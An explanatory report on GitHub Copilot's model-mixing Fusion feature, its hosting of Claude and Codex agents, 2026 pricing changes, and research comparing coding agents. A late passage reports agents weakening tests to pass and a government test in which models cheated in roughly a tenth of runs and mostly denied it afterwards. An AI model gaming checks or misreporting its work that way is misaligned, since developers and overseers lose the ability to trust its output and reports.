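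Fusion combines GitHub's earlier automatic model selection with the HydraFusion research project. It mainly uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose agents GitHub also hosts. When Fusion launched, Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) listed Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and the Astra and Sol versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 among the models it could use.

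GitHub can have OpenAI's model check the work of Anthropic's in a single session. The Claude and Codex agents can't do this because each runs only on its own maker's models, so Maya would have to arrange the check between them by hand. GitHub thus uses its rivals' models to offer a product that neither rival offers on GitHub.

#### GitHub's claims and who measured them

Outsiders ran only some of the tests behind GitHub's claims for Fusion. The best independent evidence is from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems. It ran Fusion at its Max setting through three sets of programming tasks and gave each set equal weight in its Coding Agent Index. Fusion scored 60, against 62 for Claude Code with Opus 5.5 at its own highest setting. Fusion cost $5.59 per task and Claude Code cost $11.42. Cognition's Devin Fusion also scored 62 and cost $8.00 per task.

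Fusion narrowly led on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, with a score of 71. On FrontierCode, which tests changes to a repository, it scored 51 and Claude Code scored 56. Maya's tasks are closer to those in FrontierCode, so the gap may be wider for her than the two points in the overall scores. Artificial Analysis also found that Fusion processed about half as much text per task as Claude Code, so its low cost came at least partly from processing less text, not just from using cheaper models.

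GitHub also said Fusion took about 40% less time than Claude Code on these tasks. Franzen (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance*, pointed out that Artificial Analysis hadn't published figures for time, so that comparison was GitHub's own. Satya Nadella advertised savings of up to 77%, which was the largest saving, not the average, in a different test that GitHub ran itself with Copilot's harness.

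GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* (2026) reported in September that the research project had matched or beaten Claude Opus 5 at a lower estimated cost, again in GitHub's own tests.

Fusion's results have improved since. On 17 November GitHub (2026) said that Fusion Max had completed 71.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, 5.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. It also said that Fusion cost 57% less than Opus 5.5 and 88% less than Fable 5.2. Stanford, Harbor and the Laude Institute host the public rankings, so outsiders can compare agents on the same tasks under the same rules. In December GitHub's *Copilot Fusion* (2026) announced that Fusion had taken first place on the Artificial Analysis index, after trailing by two points in October.

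These results give customers a good reason to try Fusion. They also change GitHub's position as a host. In February it offered Claude and Codex beside its own agent, which many programmers found weaker. It now advertises its own product as better and cheaper than Anthropic's, while still selling Anthropic's agent on the next line of the menu.

### Microsoft's own coding models

Microsoft also makes models that compete with those of its suppliers. On 17 November, GitHub added two of them to Copilot (GitHub, 2026). MAI Code 2 is for difficult work, such as tracing a fault through many files. MAI Code 2 Flash is a cheaper model for routine fixes and explanations. Of the two, only Flash is available on the free and student plans.

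GitHub makes Microsoft's MAI Code 2 available in much the same way as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Customers can select either model in the same ten places, and both are on by default for companies that haven't changed the general policy. In its published terms, at least, GitHub didn't make Anthropic's model less available to favor Microsoft's.

The possible conflict of interest is in Fusion. On the same day, GitHub added Microsoft's MAI Code 2 to Fusion Standard, the level for everyday work. It also added an OpenAI model to High and an Anthropic model to Max. Most requests are presumably for everyday work, so Standard could bring Microsoft's model a lot of use from people who didn't choose it.

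Microsoft may well earn more when Fusion picks Microsoft's own model, MAI Code 2, because it then pays no outside supplier. That gives GitHub a reason to choose MAI Code 2 even when a Claude model would do slightly better, though there is no evidence that it does so. MAI Code 2 may also be the best value for a simple fix, in which case the customer benefits too. To find out, an outsider would need to know how often Fusion picks each model and how often customers have to redo the work.

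### Who makes the choice now

When customers turn on Fusion, GitHub chooses the model for them. In October 2024 GitHub had argued that developers should be able to choose between models because each was good at different things, but two years later it argued that they shouldn't have to. Mario Rodriguez told Franzen that the aim was to let people concentrate on what they wanted their software to do, without having to "be constantly thinking about a model".

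GitHub's announcement also quoted Hari Pokhrel, an engineer at AT&T, who said programmers there would choose a powerful model for a hard task and then forget to switch back, so the company overpaid for simple work. Pokhrel said Fusion Standard had reduced that waste. GitHub published this customer's statement to announce its own product, but the habit Pokhrel describes is plausible.

Thornton (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Fusion*, was also happy to let GitHub choose the models. He used Fusion for most of his work and liked it best for selecting models and getting other models to review the results. But a customer who lets GitHub decide how many models to use also lets it decide how much to spend, and Thornton wanted to know how much the extra review helped, especially at the High and Max levels, where he would be paying for it.

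GitHub still gives customers several ways to control which models they use. Programmers can select a particular model. Daniel can see which models Fusion uses and remove one from Fusion while leaving it available to people who select it by name. If he distrusted MAI Code 2, or had a contract that ruled out a particular supplier, he could exclude the models concerned for the whole group. He has more control over Fusion than Maya does, which fits GitHub's habit of designing for administrators.

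He can also make Fusion the default for everyone. GitHub's *Enterprises can default to auto model selection* (2026) announced a similar option for administrators in July, covering the older automatic setting. Programmers could still pick another model for each conversation, but many won't. VS Code now opens new sessions in the Copilot harness, so a new programmer at the shop could start with GitHub's agent and GitHub's choice of models without having decided on either. Claude and Codex would still be available, but the programmer would have to look for them.

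GitHub is also discounting that default. Fusion charges each model's standard rate, but for a limited time customers on paid plans get 30% off model costs when they use it. During the offer, the same work by the same Claude model costs less if GitHub picks the model than if Maya does.

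## Who pays for the rival agents

In February 2026, a session with Claude or Codex on GitHub used one of the customer's premium requests, however long the agent worked. GitHub counted use of Copilot's more demanding features in premium requests. A session also used GitHub Actions minutes, the time it spent running on GitHub's servers. Customers had an allowance of both. GitHub set this price for the public preview only.

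Microsoft's *Compare GitHub Copilot plans* lists how many premium requests each plan included in early 2026. Dividing a plan's monthly price by that number gives the price of one session.

| Plan | Monthly price | Premium requests | Price of one session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | 300 | 3.3 cents |
| Pro+ | $39 | 1,500 | 2.6 cents |
| Business | $19 per user | 300 per user | 6.3 cents |
| Enterprise | $39 per user | 1,000 per user | 3.9 cents |

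Maya's shop was on Copilot Business, so giving the tax bug to all three agents would have cost it about 19 cents.

GitHub counted only the prompts that people sent, not the steps an agent took by itself, but its own costs depended on how often the agent called the model. If Claude worked on a task all afternoon, the shop still paid 6.3 cents, while each extra call to Anthropic's model added to GitHub's costs. Longer Codex tasks also raised costs without raising the price, although Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and may mostly have been paying for computing power.

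Copilot's own agent was just as exposed because it ran on models from the same two companies, so the rival agents didn't create the problem. They did make it easier for a customer to start three long sessions when one would have been enough.

### The price of one long session

Since 1 June 2026, GitHub has charged by the token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of one. It adds up the price of the tokens a session uses and converts the total into AI credits, worth one cent each. The rate depends on the model, and GitHub's *How model pricing works* gives each model three main prices, for new input, cached input and output.

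Cached input is text that the model has already processed in the session. Agents use a lot of it because the harness resends the conversation so far with every call. Suppose Maya asks Claude to move the shop's checkout to a new payment system, and the harness calls the model 60 times. If each call repeats 50,000 tokens on average, the session uses 3 million tokens of cached input. Suppose also that files and test results add 300,000 tokens of new input, and the model writes 60,000 tokens of output.

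With Claude Opus 5.5, at the rates GitHub listed in late November, the session would cost:

- 3 million cached tokens at $0.20 per million, or $0.60
- 300,000 new input tokens at $4 per million, or $1.20
- 60,000 output tokens at $20 per million, or $1.20

The total is $3.00, or 300 credits. It would be $3.30 if GitHub charged all the new input at the higher rate for storing text in the cache.

A Pro+ subscription still costs $39 a month. According to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*, it now includes 3,900 base credits, equal in value to the plan's price, and a "flex allotment" of 3,100 more, which GitHub can change as the cost of AI changes. The next table shows how many sessions of this size the credits cover with four models.

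| Model | Cost of the session | Sessions from 3,900 credits | Sessions from 7,000 credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $4.50 | 8 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $3.00 | 13 | 23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $1.50 | 26 | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.09 | 433 | 777 |

In February the same $39 covered 1,500 sessions of any length. Even with the flex allotment, a long session on Opus 5.5 now costs a Pro+ subscriber more than sixty times as much as a session did then.

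That comparison overstates what most people lost, since nobody was likely to run 1,500 long sessions in a month. A realistic heavy user might have run two each working day, or about 44 a month. At current Opus 5.5 rates, those sessions would cost $132, while the user would have paid $39. GitHub may pay Anthropic less than the listed rates, so its loss on such a customer could have been smaller.

The table also uses the same token count for every model, although different models are unlikely to need the same number. A cheap model may not save money if it takes three attempts or gets the payment system wrong. An agent's work can also cost more than $3. Artificial Analysis measured $11.42 per task for Claude Code at its highest setting, and at that price the Pro+ allowance would cover six tasks.

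The price of small jobs rose much less. If each of Maya's three attempts at the tax bug used a tenth of the tokens in the long session, at the same rates, the three would cost 90 cents in total instead of 19. Having Copilot review the drafts would add to the cost. GitHub estimates that a review at the Balanced level, which it chose in August as the new default, costs $1.50 on average, though reviewing a short fix should cost less.

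### The limits of April 2026

On 20 April, eleven weeks after the launch, GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers for the Pro, Pro+ and Student plans and tightened the limits on existing ones (GitHub, 2026). It said that long sessions running in parallel were using far more computing power than it had designed the plans for, and that it was now common for "a handful of requests to incur costs that exceed the plan ...". Four sessions like the one in the worked example would cost more than the $10 Pro plan.

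The two limits were based on tokens and were separate from premium requests. One applied to short periods of heavy use and the other to a whole week. A subscriber could therefore have to stop with hundreds of premium requests left. A subscriber who reached the weekly limit could continue only with the model that GitHub picked automatically.

GitHub also removed Anthropic's Opus models from the Pro plan and said that Pro+ would keep only the newest, Opus 4.7. It had begun letting people choose an Opus model for the Claude agent six days earlier. Pro subscribers presumably kept the agent but could no longer use it with Anthropic's strongest models.

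In the announcement, GitHub also advised customers near their limits to run fewer tasks in parallel. In February it had invited the same customers to assign one issue to Claude, Codex and Copilot at once.

GitHub offered refunds to individual subscribers who cancelled by 20 May. It began accepting new individual subscribers again on 17 June, according to GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026). It had also stopped companies from buying Copilot Business through its website, and did not announce that business sign-ups would reopen until 28 August.

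### From requests to credits

On 27 April, a week after the limits, Mario Rodriguez announced that GitHub would replace premium requests with AI credits. He called the old model "no longer sustainable". He wrote that a quick question and an agent session of several hours could cost a customer the same, and that GitHub had absorbed much of the difference.

GitHub kept the price of every plan the same and included credits worth that amount, so Copilot Business, at $19, came with $19 in credits. It stopped letting customers who had used up their premium requests continue with a cheaper model. Annual subscribers could keep premium requests until their plan expired, but GitHub raised the number of requests that many models used.

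The change affected companies later than individuals. From June to August, existing customers got 3,000 credits per user on Copilot Business and 7,000 on Copilot Enterprise. In September the allowances fell to 1,900 and 3,900.

The credits go into a shared pool, according to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises*. If the shop has 20 programmers on Copilot Business, its pool is 38,000 credits, enough for 126 long sessions on Opus 5.5. In February its programmers could have started 6,000 sessions between them. But pooling lets Maya use credits that a colleague on holiday doesn't need. Daniel can set a budget for the whole enterprise, an organisation, a department or a single person. If Maya reaches her own limit, she loses access to Copilot even if the pool still has credits.

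#### How customers reacted

Many customers were angry. GitHub's announcement thread drew more than 400 comments and nearly 900 downvotes, according to Enterprise DNA's *GitHub Copilot Ends Flat Pricing June 1*. In June, *Combien coûte l'IA*, on the French site Developpez.com, reported that some users said they had used up a month's credits in a day. That is quite possible with agents, since a Pro subscriber with 1,500 credits would run out after five long sessions on Opus 5.5.

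Complaints like these come mainly from heavy users, and metering was better for some others. A table published by the Indiana Office of Technology, which runs computer services for the state government, shows that a typical Copilot chat with Claude Opus 5 uses about 3.5 credits. At that rate, a Copilot Business user's monthly allowance covers around 543 chats, compared with the old allowance of 300 premium requests. People who only asked Copilot questions could therefore ask more of them after June, but those who relied on agents got far less.

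Large organisations also worried about predicting the bill. In *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*, Foley (2026) quoted her colleague Rob Sanfilippo, who thought the number of tokens was hard to predict and control. He advised customers to watch their costs closely and consider changing how they deployed Copilot. GitHub's *Preparing for your move to usage-based billing* describes a tool that let individual subscribers compare their old bill with an estimate of the new one. But past use is a weak guide to future bills, because one new habit, such as giving every issue to three agents, can triple the cost.

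One customer, Washington University in St. Louis, responded by ending all Copilot access under its central licence on 1 July 2026, according to its *GitHub cost model update*. Staff and students who wanted it back had to apply and name a source of funds, and the notice mentioned that they could buy other coding agents too. Copilot was no longer the easy choice that the university had already arranged.

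### Copilot without a subscription

From 28 October 2026, companies on GitHub Enterprise could use every Copilot feature without a Copilot subscription and pay only for their credits, Constantin reported. At first, they had to arrange this through GitHub's sales team. GitHub calls the new plan "Copilot access" and gives it the same features as Copilot Enterprise, which would include Claude and Codex. Companies can keep their existing plans, but they can't combine them with the new one.

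Suppose the retail group has 500 programmers, all with licences for GitHub Enterprise Cloud, the version of GitHub for large organisations. On Copilot Enterprise, the group pays $19,500 a month and gets credits worth the same amount. If its programmers use only $12,000 of credits a month, Copilot access saves the group $7,500. If they use $25,000, the group pays $25,000 on either plan, because on Copilot Enterprise it has to buy the extra $5,500 of credits.

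At these prices, Copilot access never costs the group more. The $39 seat fee had become a minimum spend, and GitHub was giving it up. But people without an Enterprise Cloud licence cost $10 a month each before they use any credits, so for them Copilot access is cheaper than Copilot Business only if they use less than $9 of credits a month.

GitHub loses revenue whenever a company gives up an idle seat. In return, programmers whose employer never bought them a Copilot seat can now try an agent without anyone approving a subscription. The risk for Daniel is that, with no prepaid allowance, 500 people can add to the bill from their first prompt unless he sets budgets.

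### Buying from Anthropic or OpenAI instead

Under the February terms, Copilot was probably the cheapest way for a programmer who used agents heavily to run Claude. That advantage has mostly gone. GitHub said it would charge the published API rates for each model. If those match the suppliers' own price lists, model use for the $3.00 session costs the same whether Maya pays GitHub or uses her own Anthropic key, though on GitHub the session also uses Actions minutes.

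For individuals, Copilot can still be cheaper than buying model use elsewhere, but the discount ends once they use up their plan's allowance. A Pro+ subscriber who uses all 7,000 credits gets $70 of model use for $39, and a Copilot Max subscriber gets $200 of it for $100. Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise have had no such bonus since August, so companies pay about what they would elsewhere and get one bill and one set of controls from GitHub.

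A heavy user choosing between Pro+ and a subscription from Anthropic or OpenAI can best compare them by how much work each allows for the money. A $39 subscription would have to allow more than 23 sessions like the one above to be better value than Pro+.

Anthropic is better placed than GitHub to let subscribers use Claude more than their subscription would buy at listed rates. Anthropic gives up some profit when it does this, but its only actual cost is the computing power. GitHub has to buy Claude from Anthropic, so the same generosity could cost it real money. GitHub may have more room to do this with OpenAI's models because of Microsoft's licence.

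### How metering changes the explanations for the launch

Metering makes it easier for GitHub to maintain its stated policy of welcoming every agent. In February, a popular Claude agent could have been expensive for GitHub, which would have given the company a reason to slow the agent down or hide it. Now the customer pays for each token. GitHub can still lose money on a Pro+ subscriber, but at listed rates no more than $31, the value of the flex allotment.

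A model also costs the same whichever agent calls it. Customers who let GitHub choose the model automatically get 10% off, but GitHub lists that discount for Copilot's own products, including its cloud agent, and doesn't mention third-party agents. If the automatic setting in third-party agents doesn't include the discount, the $3.00 session would cost $2.70 in Copilot's agent and the full $3.00 in Claude.

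Metering weakens GitHub's argument that customers don't need a separate subscription for Claude or Codex. They still don't, but this mainly spares them another contract rather than saving them money. Rodriguez's advice to set several agents to work on one problem is harder to follow when each one adds to the bill. Metering also discourages the long sessions that earn Anthropic the most.

The price change is mixed evidence for the sceptics. A company determined to stop programmers from leaving might have kept selling Claude and Codex for a few cents a session, but GitHub stopped doing so in less than four months, perhaps because it couldn't afford to continue. GitHub's restrictions also complicate the evidence that Copilot was losing to better products, because it was turning new customers away for part of the period in which JetBrains found Copilot's share falling.

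The October offer fits the defensive account better. A company that keeps its code on GitHub Enterprise no longer has to decide whether Copilot is worth a subscription, but buying Claude Code still requires a separate contract with Anthropic. GitHub also gets paid when the company's programmers spend their credits on Claude or Codex.

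## Whether a choice of agents improves the work

In February 2026 GitHub told customers that using several agents on one task would help them "surface issues earlier". For the tax bug, Maya could give each agent one of the three review roles that Mario Rodriguez proposed. The agent checking the architecture, or how the program's parts depend on each other, might point out that the shop adds tax in two places and should have one shared function. The agent looking for edge cases might check what happens to tax-exempt goods. The agent proposing the smallest safe change might just delete one tax calculation. Maya would still have to choose between the shared function and the deletion, which is a smaller change.

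GitHub published no measurements with this advice, and none of the studies described below tested Agent HQ. Most use pull requests from before August 2025, when Agent HQ didn't yet exist. The studies can show whether agents have different strengths, but not whether Maya's shop would ship fewer mistakes by using three.

The review roles also don't require agents from three companies. Maya could give all three roles to Claude in separate sessions. Adding Codex and Copilot helps only if they catch things that Claude misses.

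### Five agents on real projects

The main source of evidence is AIDev, a collection of pull requests that agents opened in public projects on GitHub. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) identified these pull requests by signs such as a branch name beginning with "codex/" or a line crediting Claude as co-author. By 22 June 2025 they had collected 456,535 pull requests from Codex, Devin, Copilot's agent, Cursor and Claude Code. In a sample from popular projects, maintainers had merged 76.8% of people's pull requests, 65.3% of Codex's and 38.2% of Copilot's.

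The collection has since doubled. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers 932,791 pull requests, including 33,596 from projects that at least 100 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked). Several 2026 studies use this smaller set because it includes reviews and comments.

Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, examined whether different agents suit different work, using 7,156 closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had commented on or reviewed. Acceptance varied greatly by type of task. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. Agents differed most clearly on bug fixes, where maintainers accepted 83.0% of Codex's, 80.4% of Cursor's and 45.6% of Devin's. Claude Code had the highest acceptance rates for documentation (92.3%) and new features (72.6%). Pinna and colleagues concluded that programmers might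 want to combine agents, which is close to GitHub's advice.

Pinna and colleagues' numbers support that advice less well for the three agents GitHub offers. Claude Code's documentation score comes from only about 13 pull requests. Of the 64 comparisons they made between pairs of agents, only six showed a statistically significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. Only one of those six compared two agents that Maya can choose on GitHub, and in it Codex did better than Copilot on bug fixes. That would be a reason to give bug fixes to Codex rather than give each one to three agents.

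### Why acceptance rates don't rank the agents

The table below shows how much an agent's standing depends on the method of counting. The first column of figures covers all pull requests in the smaller AIDev set, using counts from *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026). The second gives Pinna and colleagues' rates. The third gives Kraishan's estimate of how often developers undid a merged change within 90 days.

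| Author | Merged, all pull requests | Merged, closed and discussed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 78% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 65% | 75% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 72% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 62% | 14.5% |
| Copilot's agent | 43% | 68% | 12.5% |
| People | 76% | Not measured | 11.5% |

Copilot's agent is 40 points behind Codex in the first column and 10 points behind in the second, where it also moves from behind Devin to ahead of it. Both columns draw on the same collection, but Pinna and colleagues left out pull requests that were still open, those nobody else had discussed and those from projects without a permissive licence.

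Including open pull requests lowers Copilot's acceptance rate in particular. In Li and colleagues' 2025 sample, about 30% of Copilot's pull requests were still waiting for a decision, compared with 3% of Devin's. Counting only closed pull requests raises Copilot's acceptance rate from 38% to 54% and Devin's from 49% to 50%.

A merge also doesn't prove that anyone examined the code. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that developers merged more than half of the accepted agent pull requests within six minutes after they were opened. For pull requests that received a review or comment, the median time to merge was 2.2 hours.

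The agents also get their work in different ways. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), maintainers assign an issue to Copilot's agent, which then opens the pull request itself. Developers start Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly, for instance from an editor or a terminal. A developer who dislikes Claude Code's work can discard it before opening a pull request, so the failure is never counted in the statistics. A failed attempt by Copilot's agent is more likely to be public.

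Copilot's agent also got a different mix of tasks. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), bug fixes made up about 40% of Copilot's pull requests but only 20% of Codex's.

Finally, projects have different standards and habits. Russo estimated that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to be merged or closed, even after controlling for the agent, the size of the change and the type of task. Only 8.3% of the repositories had received work from more than one of the five agents, so most comparisons between Codex and Claude Code are also comparisons between different groups of maintainers.

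### What happened after the merge

Reverts are stronger evidence of poor work, because someone has to decide that a merged change was bad enough to undo. Codex's changes were reverted about half as often as those of people working in similar projects. Devin's were reverted somewhat more often than people's, and Kraishan found no clear difference between people and the other three agents.

This is the best sign that the choice of agent matters, but it has some of the same problems. Nobody assigned tasks to agents at random, so Codex may have had easier ones. Kraishan detected reverts from the messages attached to later changes, so he would have missed cases where a programmer rewrote the code without saying so in a message.

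Pull request size also complicates the security results. Kraishan searched the added code for patterns that often signal a weakness, such as a password written into a file. Such patterns appeared in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests and 4.6% of people's. But Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people's, so there was far more code that could contain one.

Other measures of what happens after a merge are less favourable to agents as a group. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Takerngsaksiri et al., 2026) examined 218 repositories and found that the odds of a pull request needing a confirmed fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people. When an agent's pull request needed a fix, the same agent wrote it 69.6% of the time. This may be only because most projects used one agent, but it also shows that an agent can often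 repair its own mistakes once somebody has pointed them out.

### Choosing an agent in late 2026

The agents in these studies ran on models that their makers have since replaced. The studies also covered the versions of Codex and Claude Code that OpenAI and Anthropic sell directly, rather than the versions on GitHub. So Maya can't tell from Codex's good results in 2025 which agent to use now.

Newer tests still find that the best model depends on the work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compared scores compiled by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but Fable led on software engineering, 167 to 164. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra first across eleven fields but judged it bad at software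 engineering.

Models with similar general scores can also differ widely in practical work. Epoch gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and marks the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees in the November round. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra on average, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index.

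A customer who can switch between suppliers can benefit from differences like these. But Maya can already switch suppliers within Copilot's own agent, so the extra agents help only if Anthropic's or OpenAI's harness gets better work from the model than GitHub's does. Claude Code led Copilot Fusion by only two points in October, so any such advantage may be small.

### Several attempts at one task

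Running agents side by side could help even if none of them is best. Suppose Claude, Codex and Copilot each fix 70% of the shop's bugs correctly, and their failures are unrelated. The chance that all three fail on the same bug is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so Maya would get at least one good fix 97.3% of the time. If they all fail on the same bugs, she would get one only 70% of the time, the same as with one agent. The real figure is probably in between, because the agents learn from much of the same public code and receive the same unclear issue.

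Maya also has to recognise the good fix. If she chose at random, her chance of success would return to 70% however many attempts she had. Automated tests can help her choose, but all three fixes for the tax bug pass the shop's tests, so she can't use those tests to decide which price customers should see first.

Pull-request studies can't measure the benefit of having a choice of agents, because they compare agents working on different tasks. A proper experiment would give the same set of issues to one agent once, to the same agent three times, and to three companies' agents once each. Reviewers who didn't know which agent wrote what would record the faults they found and the time they spent. Running the same agent three times is essential, because otherwise we couldn't tell whether any improvement came from using different companies' agents or just from making more attempts.

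Some related evidence comes from scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI reviewer. If code review works similarly, a second agent would add something, but less than a second person would. The AI reviewers were still useful, because 81.8% of the points that only they raised were correct.

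The closest evidence from programming is Copilot Fusion, which can have one model check another's work and led Artificial Analysis's index by December. We can't tell how much of that lead came from using two companies' models rather than from the extra checking or better models. Fusion also runs in GitHub's harness, so a customer could get this benefit without turning on the Claude or Codex agents.

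### Review by another company's model

An agent's code often goes to an automated reviewer from the same company. Li and colleagues found that Copilot's own review bot wrote 91.0% of the reviews that bots left on Copilot's pull requests in 2025. They warned that such a reviewer may overlook faults that the same company's coding agent also tends to miss.

In Epoch's tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason for caution. The tests compared models with people, mostly outside programming, so they don't prove that Claude would favour its own fix over Codex's. But they make both Claude and Codex doubtful judges of which fix is better. If Maya wants a model to recommend one of the three fixes, she would do better to pick one that wrote none of them, such as a Google model from Copilot's menu.

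Independent review matters most when an agent has cheated, for instance by weakening a test so that its code passes. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether models could find hidden text in computer systems, and counted shortcuts that broke the rules as cheating. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. Most of the models did not admit it when asked afterwards, so Maya can't rely on asking Claude whether it took a shortcut and needs another reviewer or the session log.

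Switching between Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents wouldn't remove this risk, because every model the institute tested for cheating attempted it. The rates for three OpenAI models were similar, from 11.4% for GPT-5.5 to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute tested the models on computer security tasks, though, and the rates could be different for coding agents on GitHub.

### The cost of reading more code

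Every extra attempt gives somebody more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

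People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the company coped mainly by using automated reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge than comparable work by the same programmers.

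He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that the company reverted, which counts against the fear that thinner review quickly lets in bad code. The finding doesn't rule out slower damage, because the revert rate doesn't capture unnoticed faults or code that is merely hard to maintain. The study also doesn't show how much the extra code was worth to the company.

Programmers at the company in He and colleagues' paper mostly meant to use what their agents wrote, but Maya expects to discard two of the three results in her test. The median AI-written pull request at that company changed 66 lines, so with three of that size she would read about 200 lines to merge 66. This wouldn't take three times as long as reading one, since she has to understand the issue only once and can reject a poor attempt quickly. But her time would soon cost more than the two extra sessions, which would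 add about 60 cents at the prices worked out earlier. A programmer who makes $60 an hour earns that in 36 seconds.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that Maya needs ten minutes to read each extra fix, and that a bad fix that reaches customers takes up five hours of the team's time. Reading two extra fixes then saves time only if it lowers the chance of a bad one by more than 6.7 percentage points. In Kraishan's data, developers reverted 12.5% of the changes that Copilot's agent had made, so at that rate the comparison would have to prevent more than half of the failures. That is a lot to expect for routine work. The extra reading is more likely to save time on the shop's payment system, where one mistake could take up far more than five hours.

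GitHub's three review roles take less work than its three-way assignment, because they can all apply to one pull request. Maya could let Codex write the fix, then ask Claude to look for edge cases and Copilot to check the architecture. She would read two sets of comments instead of two more versions of the code. Agents already start 40% of pull requests on GitHub, so most teams would probably find this easier to keep up. Maya may not need even this for the tax bug, since a single agent that asked which price customers should see first would have exposed the gap in the issue before anyone wrote any code.
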